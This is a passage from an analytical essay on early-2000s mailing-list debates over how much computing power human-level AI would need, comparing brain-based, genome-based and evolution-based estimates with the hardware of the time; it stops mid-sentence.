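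Yudkowsky gave no figures for these dates. The third option also had a problem, because the Internet of 1999 was far too slow to work as one computer, and he admitted that it needed serious improvements. Even with them, the plan would work only if the early AI wrote distributed software better than people do. He found this fairly plausible, since people have no intuitions about programs spread over thousands of machines. His claim about the hardware therefore depended on the abilities of a program that nobody had written.

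Yudkowsky's argument also required less computing power than Brown's. His seed AI would begin "a lot dumber than human", so it did not need as much computing power as a brain at the start. Davis objected in August 1999 that whatever hardware the first version needed would also limit every later version. Yudkowsky replied that the first version would probably waste so much computing power that, once the AI had rewritten its own code, the same machine could run a mind beyond the human level. He was less sure that it could run a superintelligence. No seed AI existed, so nobody could check how much computing power one would waste.

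### The argument from the genome

John Clark based his argument on the length of the brain's genetic instructions rather than the brain's size. He took the human genome to be 6 billion base pairs long, which at 2 bits per pair comes to 1.5 gigabytes. He discarded 80% of this as junk, leaving 300 megabytes. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ by only about 1%, so he thought it generous to suppose that a tenth of the remainder had anything to do with intelligence. Thirty megabytes would then be enough to specify a mind that learns as a newborn baby does. Clark concluded that modern hardware was "probably adequate" for an AI seed unless the brain was a quantum computer, though he had no idea what the 30 megabytes were.

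Curt Adams replied about an hour later that DNA is only a blueprint for the hardware that does the brain's computing. He said Clark had shown that people could store the blueprint of an intelligent machine, but that building the machine was a different problem, and that until they built it they could hardly tell whether the blueprint was any good. Clark answered that DNA is a recipe rather than a blueprint, because its parts do not correspond one to one with parts of the body.

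Clark was right about recipes, but Adams's objection applies to them too. A short set of instructions can take any amount of work to carry out. Marcus Hutter's AIXI takes only a few lines to write down but needs unlimited computing power. The brain is a less extreme example. Its 30 megabytes of instructions direct the growth of about 100 trillion synapses, for which Moravec allowed 100,000 gigabytes of memory, about three million times as much. Clark's calculation gives some reason to think that the missing program is short, but it can't show that a 1999 computer could run it.

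### Deering's five reasons

In June 2002 Deering attacked the brain-based estimates directly, with five reasons why they were "seriously inflated". Leitl quoted and answered each of them.

Leitl began by noting that able people had kept raising the estimates. Moravec's had grown a hundredfold. Leitl also saw little hope that they would fall, because neuroscientists kept finding that the brain used odd physical side effects of its own cells to do useful work. This made an accurate model of the brain "a stark nightmare". But Deering had not proposed an accurate model. The details would matter only if a program had to copy them to be intelligent, and nobody knew whether it did.

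Deering pointed out that many neurons control blood pressure, hormones, balance and movement, and would be no help in designing molecular machines. Leitl replied that the rest of the nervous system handles these functions and that the brain generally does not. That is wrong as stated, because the brainstem helps control heart rate and breathing, and the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons.

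Leitl also argued that an AGI would need a body, or at least an internal model of the outside world, and so would spend about the same share of its computing on these as a brain does. An AGI does need to represent the world, but it doesn't have to keep its balance, and language models have since done a great deal of intellectual work without bodies. Deering's argument is stronger here, but it lowers Moravec's estimate by less than it seems to, because Moravec scaled by brain volume and the cerebellum takes up only about a tenth of that.

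**Spare neurons.** Deering thought the brain must be massively redundant because its parts are delicate, and wrote that a person can lose half of it with only a slight fall in IQ. Leitl replied that redundancy was the wrong word. He said that a damaged brain loses ability gradually and other regions take over some of the work, but a small injury in the wrong place can still destroy a whole function, and anyone who lost every second or third neuron at random would notice. Leitl was right that an engineer can't just leave out half the brain. But Bostrom had allowed in a June 1999 message that the brain's memory might be highly redundant, and that reliable artificial neurons might need much less redundancy. "We simply don't know", he wrote. Even if Deering was right that half the brain is spare, leaving it out would only halve the computing power needed.

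Deering thought that evolution had produced very inefficient methods of computing, which human designers could improve. Leitl asked what they were inefficient compared with, since evolution had also produced the human designers. Some scientists thought that the brain reasons by a kind of natural selection among competing plans, and simulated evolution, running on poor hardware, had already beaten people at a few narrow design tasks. Leitl had already written in September 1999 that AI would come from methods modelled on living things and that "human-coded AI will never become relevant".

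This reply misses Deering's point, because Leitl was defending evolution as a way of finding designs, while Deering was criticising one of the designs it found. A good search method can still produce a wasteful brain, especially if it has to build with slow cells and can't start over. The brain is also plainly wasteful at some tasks. A desktop of 2002 could do billions of additions in the time a person takes to do one. But Deering gave no reason to expect a saving anywhere near that large for general problem solving.

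Some estimates multiplied the number of neurons by their maximum firing rate. Deering objected that most neurons are not doing productive work at any given moment, and that if they all fired at once the result would be "something like super epilepsy". Kurzweil's estimate, which also appears in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, similarly assumes 200 computations a second at every connection. If the average were only one a second, his total would fall from 2 × 10¹⁶ computations a second to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's figure. A computer can also take advantage of idle circuits by using one processor for many neurons in turn, as the CAM-Brain Machine did.

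Leitl called estimates based on average firing rates "complete hogwash" because they left out the exact timing of signals and any processing elsewhere in the cell. Bostrom had raised a similar doubt in 1999. He suggested that a neuron's branches might multiply incoming signals as well as add them, in which case estimates based on simple multiplication would understate the brain's computing power. Deering was right that these estimates assumed too much activity, but as Leitl pointed out, they might also have assumed too little work per signal. These errors would at least partly offset each other, and nobody in 2002 could say which was larger.

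**Counterproductive functions.** Deering called the brain "seriously screwed up" as a device for solving technical problems, and thought it was a miracle that it could solve any. Leitl couldn't see how this set any limit on the computing needed, and he was right. Deering's point is a reason to think that something could be cleverer than a person, but not that it would need less computing.

### How much did the five reasons have to save?

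At Eder's prices, $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion FLOP/s in March 2002. With three doublings, Deering was therefore claiming that 20 billion FLOP/s would be enough for human-level problem solving. Moravec's figure is 5,000 times higher and Kurzweil's is a million times higher. (A desktop with a peak of 4 billion FLOP/s brings the first of these down to about 3,000.)

The table below gives a generous number for each of Deering's reasons. To account for the neurons that run the body, it subtracts the whole cerebellum, by volume from Moravec's estimate and by neuron count from Kurzweil's. Moravec didn't use firing rates, but he treated every part of the brain as being as busy as the retina, so the table uses the assumption that only a tenth of the brain is busy at once.

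| | Saving against Moravec's estimate | Saving against Kurzweil's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that run the body | 1.1 times | 5 times |
| Spare neurons | 2 times | 2 times |
| Idle neurons | 10 times | 200 times |
| All three together | 22 times | 2,000 times |
| Saving that Deering needed | 5,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Left for better engineering to save | about 230 times | 500 times |

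Even with all these allowances, Deering's argument required human programmers' designs to be several hundred times more efficient than evolution's. Moravec's estimate makes this even harder to achieve, because it already includes some of that saving by assuming efficient programs that replace whole groups of neurons.

Uncertainty about the brain was not large enough to close the gap either. When list members estimated in 1999 how small a future computer with the brain's capacity might be, Bostrom suggested that the answer could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude (about a factor of a hundred). Deering's claim would be true only if the error were a factor of several thousand, in one direction.

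Leitl ended by accusing Deering of confusing raw computing with intelligence, and remarked that a kilogram of neurons in liquid culture is usually not very intelligent. This is a little unfair, since Deering had claimed only that the desktop could run suitable software. Leitl's "bootstrap issue" is a stronger objection, but it concerns how anyone would get that software, and leaves open whether a desktop could run it.

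### McCarthy and the computers of thirty years earlier

John McCarthy went much further than Deering. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a Q&A for general readers, McCarthy (2007) thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He acknowledged that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

McCarthy had given the same answer in earlier versions of the page. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000), dated 4 April 2000, has the same wording, and the answer also appears in a translated copy of McCarthy (1999), *What is AI?*, which he had revised in November 1999. He may have given it even earlier, since he deposited a version in an online archive in February 1998. He never changed the "30 years", so it referred to machines from about 1969 in the 1999 version and from about 1977 in the last.

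McCarthy had held this opinion even longer. Moravec remembered him defending it in the early 1970s, when AI researchers had machines of about 1 MIPS. A 2002 desktop was a few thousand times as fast, so McCarthy's view implied that AI needed less computing power than Deering thought.

He had once been more cautious. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of those computers.

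McCarthy based his answer on how programs worked rather than on the size of the brain. He believed that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person at a task, its programmers don't understand how the task is done. His main example was chess. A machine that cost a few hundred dollars could play at master level by looking at hundreds of thousands of positions, and beating a world champion by the same method took 200 million positions a second. People examine far fewer. McCarthy concluded that chess programs used computation to make up for a lack of understanding, and that programmers who understood more could get the same play with far less computation. He complained that competition had ruined chess as a subject for science, as if geneticists after 1910 had started breeding fruit flies for races.

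Moravec used the same chess match to argue for the opposite conclusion. He estimated that Deep Blue did about as much computing as the part of Kasparov's brain that was playing chess. McCarthy had counted the positions a player considers, and by that measure Deep Blue did millions of times as much work as Kasparov. Moravec instead counted the operations in the brain that let a player see at a glance which few positions are worth considering. If those operations are unavoidable, a human player does far more computing than McCarthy counted, and a 1-MIPS computer could never have matched one. McCarthy was right if a much shorter calculation would pick out the same positions. He expected such calculations to exist, but he could not produce the one that would have settled the question for chess.

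McCarthy's second example was Go. Programs played it very badly, which he called a "scandalous weakness". People divide a Go position into parts, analyse each part separately and then work out how the parts affect each other, and he thought the programs lacked a mechanism for doing this. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, although nobody had programmed this mechanism into it. It had learned from millions of positions, using large amounts of hardware. McCarthy was right that Go programs lacked an important idea, but the idea that worked was a way to use more computing power.

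Marvin Minsky and the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram agreed with McCarthy that existing machines were powerful enough. In Minsky (1996), *Smart Machines*, Minsky discussed complicated theories of the mind, such as Freud's, that psychologists had never managed to test on people under controlled conditions. He thought that computers were now "powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds", as long as somebody described them clearly enough to program. In his talk *HAL Isn’t Here?*, Wolfram guessed that the standard computers of the day had enough memory and speed. He thought there was no machine like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because nobody was seriously trying to build one and some basic scientific ideas were missing.

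The people who held these opinions knew computers very well, and two of them had helped found the field, but they had little evidence about human-level intelligence in particular. Programmers often find ways to make a program thousands of times faster, and someone who has watched this happen for forty years may reasonably expect it to happen again. But it is much harder to predict how much faster a program can be made before anyone has written even a poor version of it.

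### Enough for an animal

In August 2002, Voss claimed that current technology was adequate for AGI. His claim resembles McCarthy's, but Voss was writing mainly about animal-level ability, and gave a dog as an example of its upper end.

Moravec's method of scaling computing power by brain volume gives a rough idea of how much less this lower target would require. A mouse's brain is about 0.4 cubic centimetres and a dog's about 70, compared with 1,500 for a person.

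| Brain | Operations per second by Moravec's method | Compared with $1,000 of computing in March 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 3 × 10¹⁰ | about 11 times too slow |
| Dog | 5 × 10¹² | about 2,000 times too slow |
| Human | 10¹⁴ | 40,000 times too slow |

A small cluster could have matched a mouse's computing power, and the Earth Simulator could have provided several times a dog's. Deering's three doublings would have provided slightly less than a mouse's. Voss's claim was therefore much easier to defend than Deering's, even for someone who accepted Moravec's figures.

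Voss had one good reason to expect a modest machine to be enough. The world contains far more detail than any system can use, so his design would choose which data to process and how closely to look at them, and ignoring most of its input would reduce the computing it needed. But he admitted that generality brings a "hefty" loss of efficiency. He wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. A general system therefore needs more computing for each task than a specialised one, and only the needs of specialised programs had been measured.

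Voss described abstract thought, language and formal reasoning as "just" more elaborate forms of the pattern processing that animals do. If he was right, researchers might get from a working animal-level system to a human-level one without another major new idea. But they would need much more hardware, about twenty times as much as for a dog if Moravec's scaling holds.

### Does speed matter at all?

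Some people on the lists thought the speed of the hardware didn't matter. In May 2001 Jim Fehlinger wrote to the Extropians list that existing chips were "too static" for AI, which he thought needed hardware that could constantly rewire itself as nerve tissue does. James Rogers replied that this was irrelevant because a program on an ordinary computer can imitate such hardware, only more slowly. AI should therefore be possible, he argued, on any "reasonable piece of silicon". He challenged Fehlinger to name one thing the special hardware could do that software could not.

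Fehlinger asked what counted as reasonable, since no software helps if the machine is too small to run it. He was sure the answer would not be silicon. Rogers called the question irrelevant, because "AI is AI is AI", even on hardware too slow to make it useful. He also argued that the number of transistors limits how much computing a chip can do, however they are arranged, so rewirable chips could do at most ten times as much as ordinary ones.

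Rogers was right that any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough memory and time. That is a good answer to Fehlinger's doubts about silicon, but it doesn't help determine whether the machines of 2002 were enough, because a 1955 machine with sufficient storage would also meet this standard.

A year earlier, Mike Linksvayer had asked the list a more practical version of the question. He could see why an AI needed enough storage, but not why an AI on slow hardware couldn't "just be really slow". Billy Brown agreed that it could in theory, but thought a human-level AI that ran a million times slower than a person would be useless.

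Yudkowsky answered that even a slow AI would do "a great deal of good". It could rewrite its own code, however slowly, or leave most of its work to fast automatic processes and think only now and then. It would run faster on next year's hardware, and it might persuade IBM or another funder to buy more of this year's. Its makers would know they had solved the problem of intelligence, and they could put the program on a CD and give it to Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology, to run on the first nanocomputer.

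Running a million times slower than a person would hinder some of these uses more than others. One second of human thought would take the AI eleven and a half days, and an hour's work would take 114 years, so it could not make much progress on its own code. It also could not do much to persuade IBM in person, since its side of a ten-minute conversation would last nineteen years. Even its makers might struggle to be sure of what they had, because each answer that takes a person ten seconds to think of would take it about four months.

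The uses that depend on better hardware are much more convincing. The Earth Simulator had about ten thousand times the peak speed of a desktop. If the program could use all of that speed, an AI that ran a million times slower than a human on a desktop would run only a hundred times slower there, and would take about four days to do an hour of human work. If desktop speeds doubled every eighteen months to two years, the AI would reach human speed on a desktop in thirty to forty years. The design would therefore be very valuable even if the first copy was useless.

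But Brown had assumed that the AI had enough storage, and storage also affects speed. Moravec estimated that a mind needs 100,000 gigabytes. A desktop of 2002 had half a gigabyte of memory, so nearly all of the mind would have to be stored on about a thousand large hard disks. Even if the disks could supply data as fast as the desktop's own memory did, reading everything once would take thirteen hours. A program that needed all of its knowledge for every thought would therefore have been too slow on that machine, however fast the processor was. A program that needed only a small part at a time would have required a way to find that part without reading everything else.

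## Can more computing make up for missing ideas?

Many people on the lists assumed that computing can partly replace understanding, as McCarthy thought it did in chess programs. If this is also true for general intelligence, then how much hardware is enough depends on how much researchers know. The computers of 2002 could have been ample for someone who understood the problem but far too weak for everyone else. This trade-off is easiest to state precisely when computing is unlimited, because mathematicians have worked out what a program with almost no knowledge could do in that case.

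### Unlimited computing

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a general way to predict how a sequence will continue. Imagine feeding a computer programs made of coin flips. The chance of getting a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and for a 20-bit program it is about 1 in a million. Some of these random programs will print the sequence seen so far and then go on printing. Solomonoff induction uses them all to predict what comes next, and weights each by its chance of turning up. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the total weight of a sequence x as

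ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. (Programs that differ only in unused bits at the end count once.) The chance that the next bit is a 1 is the weight of x followed by 1, divided by the weight of x. After ten 1s, for example, a program that prints 1s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 1s and then switches to 0s, so the method bets on another 1.

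This method makes few mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program generates the true sequence, a bound in Hutter's paper implies that the method will make fewer than 1,400 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. A mistake here means giving the correct next bit a probability of one half or less.

Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. His idealised agent, AIXI, takes an action at each step and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program q that could be producing its surroundings and that fits everything it has observed. It also considers every policy p, meaning a rule for choosing actions. It then takes the next action of the policy with the highest value of

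Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

where V(p, q) is the total future reward that policy p would collect, up to some chosen time, if q were the true environment. No computer can do this calculation exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. A computer could get closer and closer to AIXI's choice, but it could never tell how close it was.

In November 2002 Goertzel concluded from this that general intelligence is "an unsolvable problem unless one has infinite computational resources". He was writing on the AGI list, in a thread that Hutter excerpted as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Rogers, who had an induction program of his own, asked what infinite resources had to do with it. Goertzel explained that if intelligence means maximising some quantity by acting in an environment, Hutter had already described a program that does it,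 and the remaining problem was to do it with a realistic amount of time and memory. He added that this follows only for people who accept such a definition, which Wang did not.

Even unlimited computing would leave some work for people. Hutter points out that it would make perfect chess trivial but not driving, because somebody first has to define good driving. Somebody also has to define the reward for AIXI. Computing cannot replace experience either. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent's first action leads either to reward forever or to none, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which action leads to which outcome.

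The length of a program also depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard measure of intelligence if the measure uses a different language from AIXI's own. Hutter's claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible is therefore true only relative to a choice of language.

### The cost of trying every program

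Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t operations per step. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it goes through all possible mathematical proofs up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs that it can prove never overestimate their own future reward.
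2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for up to t operations. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, observes the result and returns to step 3.

The proofs prevent a useless program from being chosen just because it outputs an enormous estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits, when programs are judged by the rewards they can be proved to get. If a program for AGI exists within those limits and its rewards can be proved in this way, AIXItl will match it.

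There are about 2^l programs to run, so each step takes about 2^l × t operations. The table gives the time for a single step on the Earth Simulator at its peak speed, allowing each program a million operations.

| Longest program | Number of programs | Time for one step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1 trillion | 7 hours |
| 60 bits | 10¹⁸ | 890 years |
| 80 bits | 10²⁴ | 930 million years |

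Eighty bits can store ten letters of text. Clark had guessed that the instructions for a mind would fill 30 megabytes, or 240 million bits. The number of programs of that length has 72 million digits. The proofs would eliminate many programs, but Hutter notes that searching for the proofs would take even longer than running the programs, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

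The table also shows that knowing one bit of the program in advance shortens the search as much as doubling the computer's speed. A computer a thousand times faster can search for a program only ten bits longer in the same time. But a researcher who already knew 20 bits of an 80-bit program would cut the search from 930 million years to 890 years, as much as a computer a million times faster would.

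In most real searches, though, partial success guides the next attempt. A locksmith who can feel when each dial of a six-digit lock is right needs at most sixty tries rather than up to a million. The computation AIXItl requires is therefore an upper bound. A search that can detect when a program is partly right might need far less, but nobody knew how much less for general intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's price for not knowing

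In August 2001, Yudkowsky suggested that cheap enough computing would probably make up for missing software ideas. Charles Hixson, a subscriber to the Extropians list, had read that a seed AI needed at least 32 processors running at 2 gigahertz, and calculated that about $10,000 would buy twice that much by the end of the year. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the number "out of thin air" as an example, and that it was for developing a seed AI, not for matching a person. If human equivalence were that cheap, he wrote, "we probably really would have AI by now, software problem or no".

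The brain-based estimates support his denial. Thirty-two such processors had a combined peak speed of about 128 billion FLOP/s, roughly 1/800 of Moravec's estimate for a brain.

Yudkowsky thought any profitable business could already afford enough hardware to start developing AI "if they knew what they were doing", and that this had probably been true even in 1995. Without that knowledge, he thought, getting AI would probably take "substantially more hardware than exists in the human mind". He gave no figures for either claim. The first claim was also only about starting development, which is much less than finishing it. In 1999 he had not expected a single supercomputer to run a seed AI before 2020.

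Yudkowsky's remark about cheap human equivalence implies that hardware could make up for a good deal of missing software. Grace's prices for 2015 count against this, unless Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was too low, because a brain's worth of computing had become cheap and AGI did not follow at once. Those prices fit better with Yudkowsky's other claim, that people who don't know how to build AGI need more than a brain's worth of computing.

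Yudkowsky was much more confident about the extreme case of a Moon made of computronium, meaning matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. It would have the power of "endless quintillions" of brains, and he doubted that he or Leitl would need even a week to "wake it up". They could evolve a population of a trillion individuals, each with the computing power of millions of brains. It might even be enough to write one program that copies itself with occasional errors and then wait, as in Tierra, a simulation in which such programs compete for computer time.

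Hixson wasn't sure he accepted this. He wrote that a big adding machine would probably stay an adding machine unless somebody aimed it at something near the right goal. More computing would allow much less efficient methods but would not supply the goal. He agreed that the evolutionary version would work. In that version, competition for survival provides the goal, so somebody still has to set up a competition that rewards intelligence.

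### What would a thousand times more speed allow?

In April 2002 Linksvayer and Leitl argued about a more realistic amount of extra computing. Some people had dismissed an AI spread across the Internet because it would be too slow. Linksvayer doubted that speed mattered so much. He reasoned that a rat's mind copied into a computer and run at many times its normal speed would presumably do no more intelligent work than a rat. An AI with an IQ of 300, however, might do extremely interesting work even at a thousandth of human speed.

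Linksvayer considered software by far the biggest challenge. He asked what people could do toward AI with hardware a thousand times faster that they couldn't already do. He noted that computers were a thousand times faster than those of the mid-1980s, when AI had last attracted great enthusiasm.

Leitl answered that AI had two bottlenecks, "hardware, and what we can do with it". He doubted the thousandfold gain, because memory bandwidth had not grown that much. But his main argument was that the first use of many big computers is to find out how to use them well. Clever methods depend on people, who are scarce and slow to train, but with more power to spare, researchers could use "more stupid brute-force approaches".

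Linksvayer (2002) replied that he had meant processor speed, and that memory bandwidth had grown about a hundredfold. He agreed that more hardware was useful, but asked how much of it anyone was using for problems on the way to AI. He thought it was clear how to make hardware faster, but far from clear how to develop adequate software. He added that even a stupid brute-force method is hard to design if it is to do anything except "generate excess heat".

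Leitl had explained how extra speed might help but had not named anything specific that a thousandfold gain would make possible. That gain would extend a blind search by only ten bits. A search that improved step by step could gain much more, but somebody would have to design one. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, gives the same general rule as Leitl, that building machine intelligence is likely to take less understanding with more hardware.

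### The bootstrap problem

Two months later, Leitl raised a "bootstrap issue" with Deering: researchers might need brute force even to find an efficient program. AIXItl is an extreme example, because it can do as well as a program that needs only t operations per step, but uses 2^l times as many operations. Once somebody had the efficient program, anyone could copy it and run it with far less computing power.

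Leitl had been working on this problem for years. In July 1999 he considered how a machine with 100,000 processors might evolve programs. Random changes to machine code nearly always break it, so he proposed first evolving a better way to change it. The machine would search for code that could alter other code without breaking it too often, use the best results to produce the next generation, and repeat. Yudkowsky objected that the result would be a very big "pattern-catcher" and that AI was not that simple. Leitl agreed that it was only a framework for an AI and would still need "a good bootstrap plan".

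By October 2000 Leitl had a two-stage plan. Researchers would first use existing hardware to search for a general way of making machines act intelligently, and the resulting system would then improve both itself and its hardware. The search would start by copying the broad features of biology's existing solution, which he thought would avoid a huge number of failures. He described a machine of a thousand signal-processing chips that would fit in a large computer case and update about a billion simple cells a hundred times a second. That is about 10¹¹ updates a second, a thousandth of Moravec's figure for a brain even if each update counts as a full operation.

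Leitl did not expect such a machine to be enough for the whole job. In September 2000 Leitl had thought that just finding an efficient way to mutate the programs would take a cubic foot of computronium, or every computer on the Internet in 15 to 20 years. The tests would also need more computing as the programs became more capable. Testing whether a program can catch a ball can take less than a second, but testing more advanced abilities might take hours. A one-hour test needs 3,600 times as much computing as a one-second test.

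Leitl's evidence that evolution could work at all came from small problems, where it had produced electronic circuits more compact than human designs. He admitted that this did not yet scale to complex tasks. People who expected to design an AGI deliberately, as Voss did, could avoid most of the search. The bootstrap problem is serious only to the extent that people can't work out the design themselves, though later AI research has also used a great deal of computing to find better methods.

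### How much computing did evolution use?

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without understanding it, so it offers a way to estimate how much such a search costs. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the estimate in three steps:

1. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. The typical ancestor was probably tiny, like a nematode worm. About 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time, each doing about 10,000 FLOP/s, which makes 10²⁵ FLOP/s in all.
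3. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The Earth Simulator would have needed about 8 × 10¹⁹ years to do this much computing. A Moon with the power of one quintillion brains, using Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, would have needed about three years. To finish in Yudkowsky's week, it would need the power of about 165 quintillion brains, which is within his "endless quintillions".

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) counted neurons instead. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate all of these neurons a billion times faster than they really ran. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron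 must be, but their own inputs imply a low end of about 10³⁴. A year at that speed takes 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's total. A year at the high end takes ten billion times more.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to set an upper limit using the energy Earth has received from the Sun. Converting that energy into computing at the efficiency of a human body or brain gave them limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. These limits look far too low. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. A 20-watt brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, so 600 million years of sunlight would allow about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Energy therefore does not rule out a figure well above Cotra's.

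An engineer would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of it involved other things, such as contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. They thought avoiding such waste might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could find no good basis for choosing between these figures. The table applies each reduction to Cotra's estimate.

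| Saving over evolution | Computing left | Time on the Earth Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 10⁵ times | 10³⁶ FLOP | 770 trillion years |
| 10¹⁰ times | 10³¹ FLOP | 8 billion years |
| 10²⁵ times | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 4 minutes |

The last row can't be realistic, because by Cotra's figures one brain does 10¹⁶ FLOP in only ten seconds. A saving that large makes sense only against Shulman and Bostrom's higher estimates. A more useful minimum is the computing one brain does while growing up and learning, which Cotra puts at 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years. The Earth Simulator would have taken nearly 800 years to do that much. Even if a search had found the right design on its first try, the fastest computer of 2002 could not have trained it to an adult level in a researcher's lifetime, unless the design learned with much less computing than a person does. By Moravec's estimate,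 the same machine could have run a finished mind at roughly human speed, so Leitl had good reason to treat finding a program and running one as separate problems.

A different objection is that these estimates count only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that a simulation of evolution must also include the world the animals live in, because their neurons respond to it. The computing this takes depends on how detailed that world has to be. Sempere puts the computing needed to run the video game *Minecraft* at about 500 billion FLOP/s. One such world would add almost nothing to the total if all of Cotra's worms could share it, but if each worm needed its own, the worlds would take 50 million times as much computing as the worms. A realistic copy of Earth could take far more.

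Shulman and Bostrom doubted that evolving intelligence would require a realistic world, and thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better. A commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* similarly suggested that an AI might play fairly simple games for a very long time. If they are right, simulating the environment could take little computing power, but somebody would have to know which games to choose.

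Shulman and Bostrom also argued that all these totals could be too low, because people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. If only one planet in a huge number ever produces human-level intelligence, then the computing done on Earth covers just one very lucky attempt, and a search would usually have to make many more. They looked for evidence that this problem doesn't undermine, such as abilities that evolved independently in several kinds of animal. This evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, but not all of them. If one of the remaining possibilities is true, Yudkowsky's Moon could run for far longer than a week without producing human-level intelligence.

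## Was the missing idea thought to be one simple algorithm or many parts?

A search on the scale of evolution was not feasible in 2002, so anyone who hoped for AGI soon had to design it. Those who were trying disagreed about how much there was to design. If only one principle was missing, somebody might find it at home, perhaps on an old computer. But if AGI needed a large system of parts or millions of facts, building it would take many people many years, even with unlimited hardware.

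### A single principle

Rogers (2003), in *Progress, and One road or many to AI?*, a post to SL4, argued that AI is "fundamentally a single problem". He compared it with transport, where an engineer who has only built trains will find it hard to design an aeroplane, but a physicist who understands how matter moves can work out either one by adding the right constraints. Rogers thought most AI researchers were like car engineers who had reached the sea and ended up with "flying car-boats" by bolting on parts made for some other problem.

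He also believed he had found the principle. His program was an attempt at an efficient version of Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that weighs every possible program. Such attempts usually fail because the memory they need grows exponentially with the complexity of the patterns they store. Rogers expected memory use to grow much more slowly on highly regular data, provided the program was good enough at finding the regularities. As it read more, it would build general models of the data and need less and less extra memory for each new piece, which he called "convergence".

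Rogers had tested the design in Python, a convenient but slow language, and had just rewritten it in C++. The new version ran at least a thousand times faster and needed about a tenth of the memory. He ran it on a 533-megahertz Apple G4, which had about a quarter of the clock speed of a good 2002 desktop. He reported that the program converged on nearly every dataset where it should, including English text, at a level "definitely comparable to human capability". He said that memory was now the main limit and that the hard part was "mostly done".

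The only evidence was Rogers's own description, which included no scores. Rogers could easily have reported the standard measure of how well a program predicts text, which is the average number of bits it needs to store each letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages and estimated in 1951 that they could manage between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The best compression programs around 2003 needed roughly two. A program that matched people would have drawn wide attention, and other researchers could have confirmed the result with a few text files. More than twenty years later, no AGI has come out of the project. Text prediction was a good target, though, because language models also learn that way, with vastly more computing power than a G4.

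Wolfram also expected the answer to look simple in hindsight. In *HAL Isn’t Here?* he guessed that people would one day wonder how everybody had missed it in the 1990s, or perhaps even the 1980s.

Pei Wang also looked for one principle, but his definition of intelligence, adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, started from the shortage of computing that Rogers was trying to overcome. His program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, attaches two numbers to everything it believes. If w observations bear on a statement and w⁺ of them support it, then

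frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

where k is a constant, usually 1. After seeing ten ravens, nine of them black, the program believes that ravens are black with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. The confidence can never reach 1, so new evidence can always change the belief. The program also divides its time among many questions and gives the best answer it has found so far, rather than working on any one of them until it is certain.

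Wang's definition of intelligence requires no minimum amount of hardware. A faster computer lets the system consider more before it has to answer, but a system on a slow computer can be intelligent too. The definition doesn't help much with Deering's question, since a program may adapt sensibly to a 1970s computer and still never design a molecular machine on it.

### A few parts that work together

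Voss thought that general intelligence needed several basic abilities and that no "single, brilliant knock-out invention" would provide them. Voss described a prototype that worked roughly like this:

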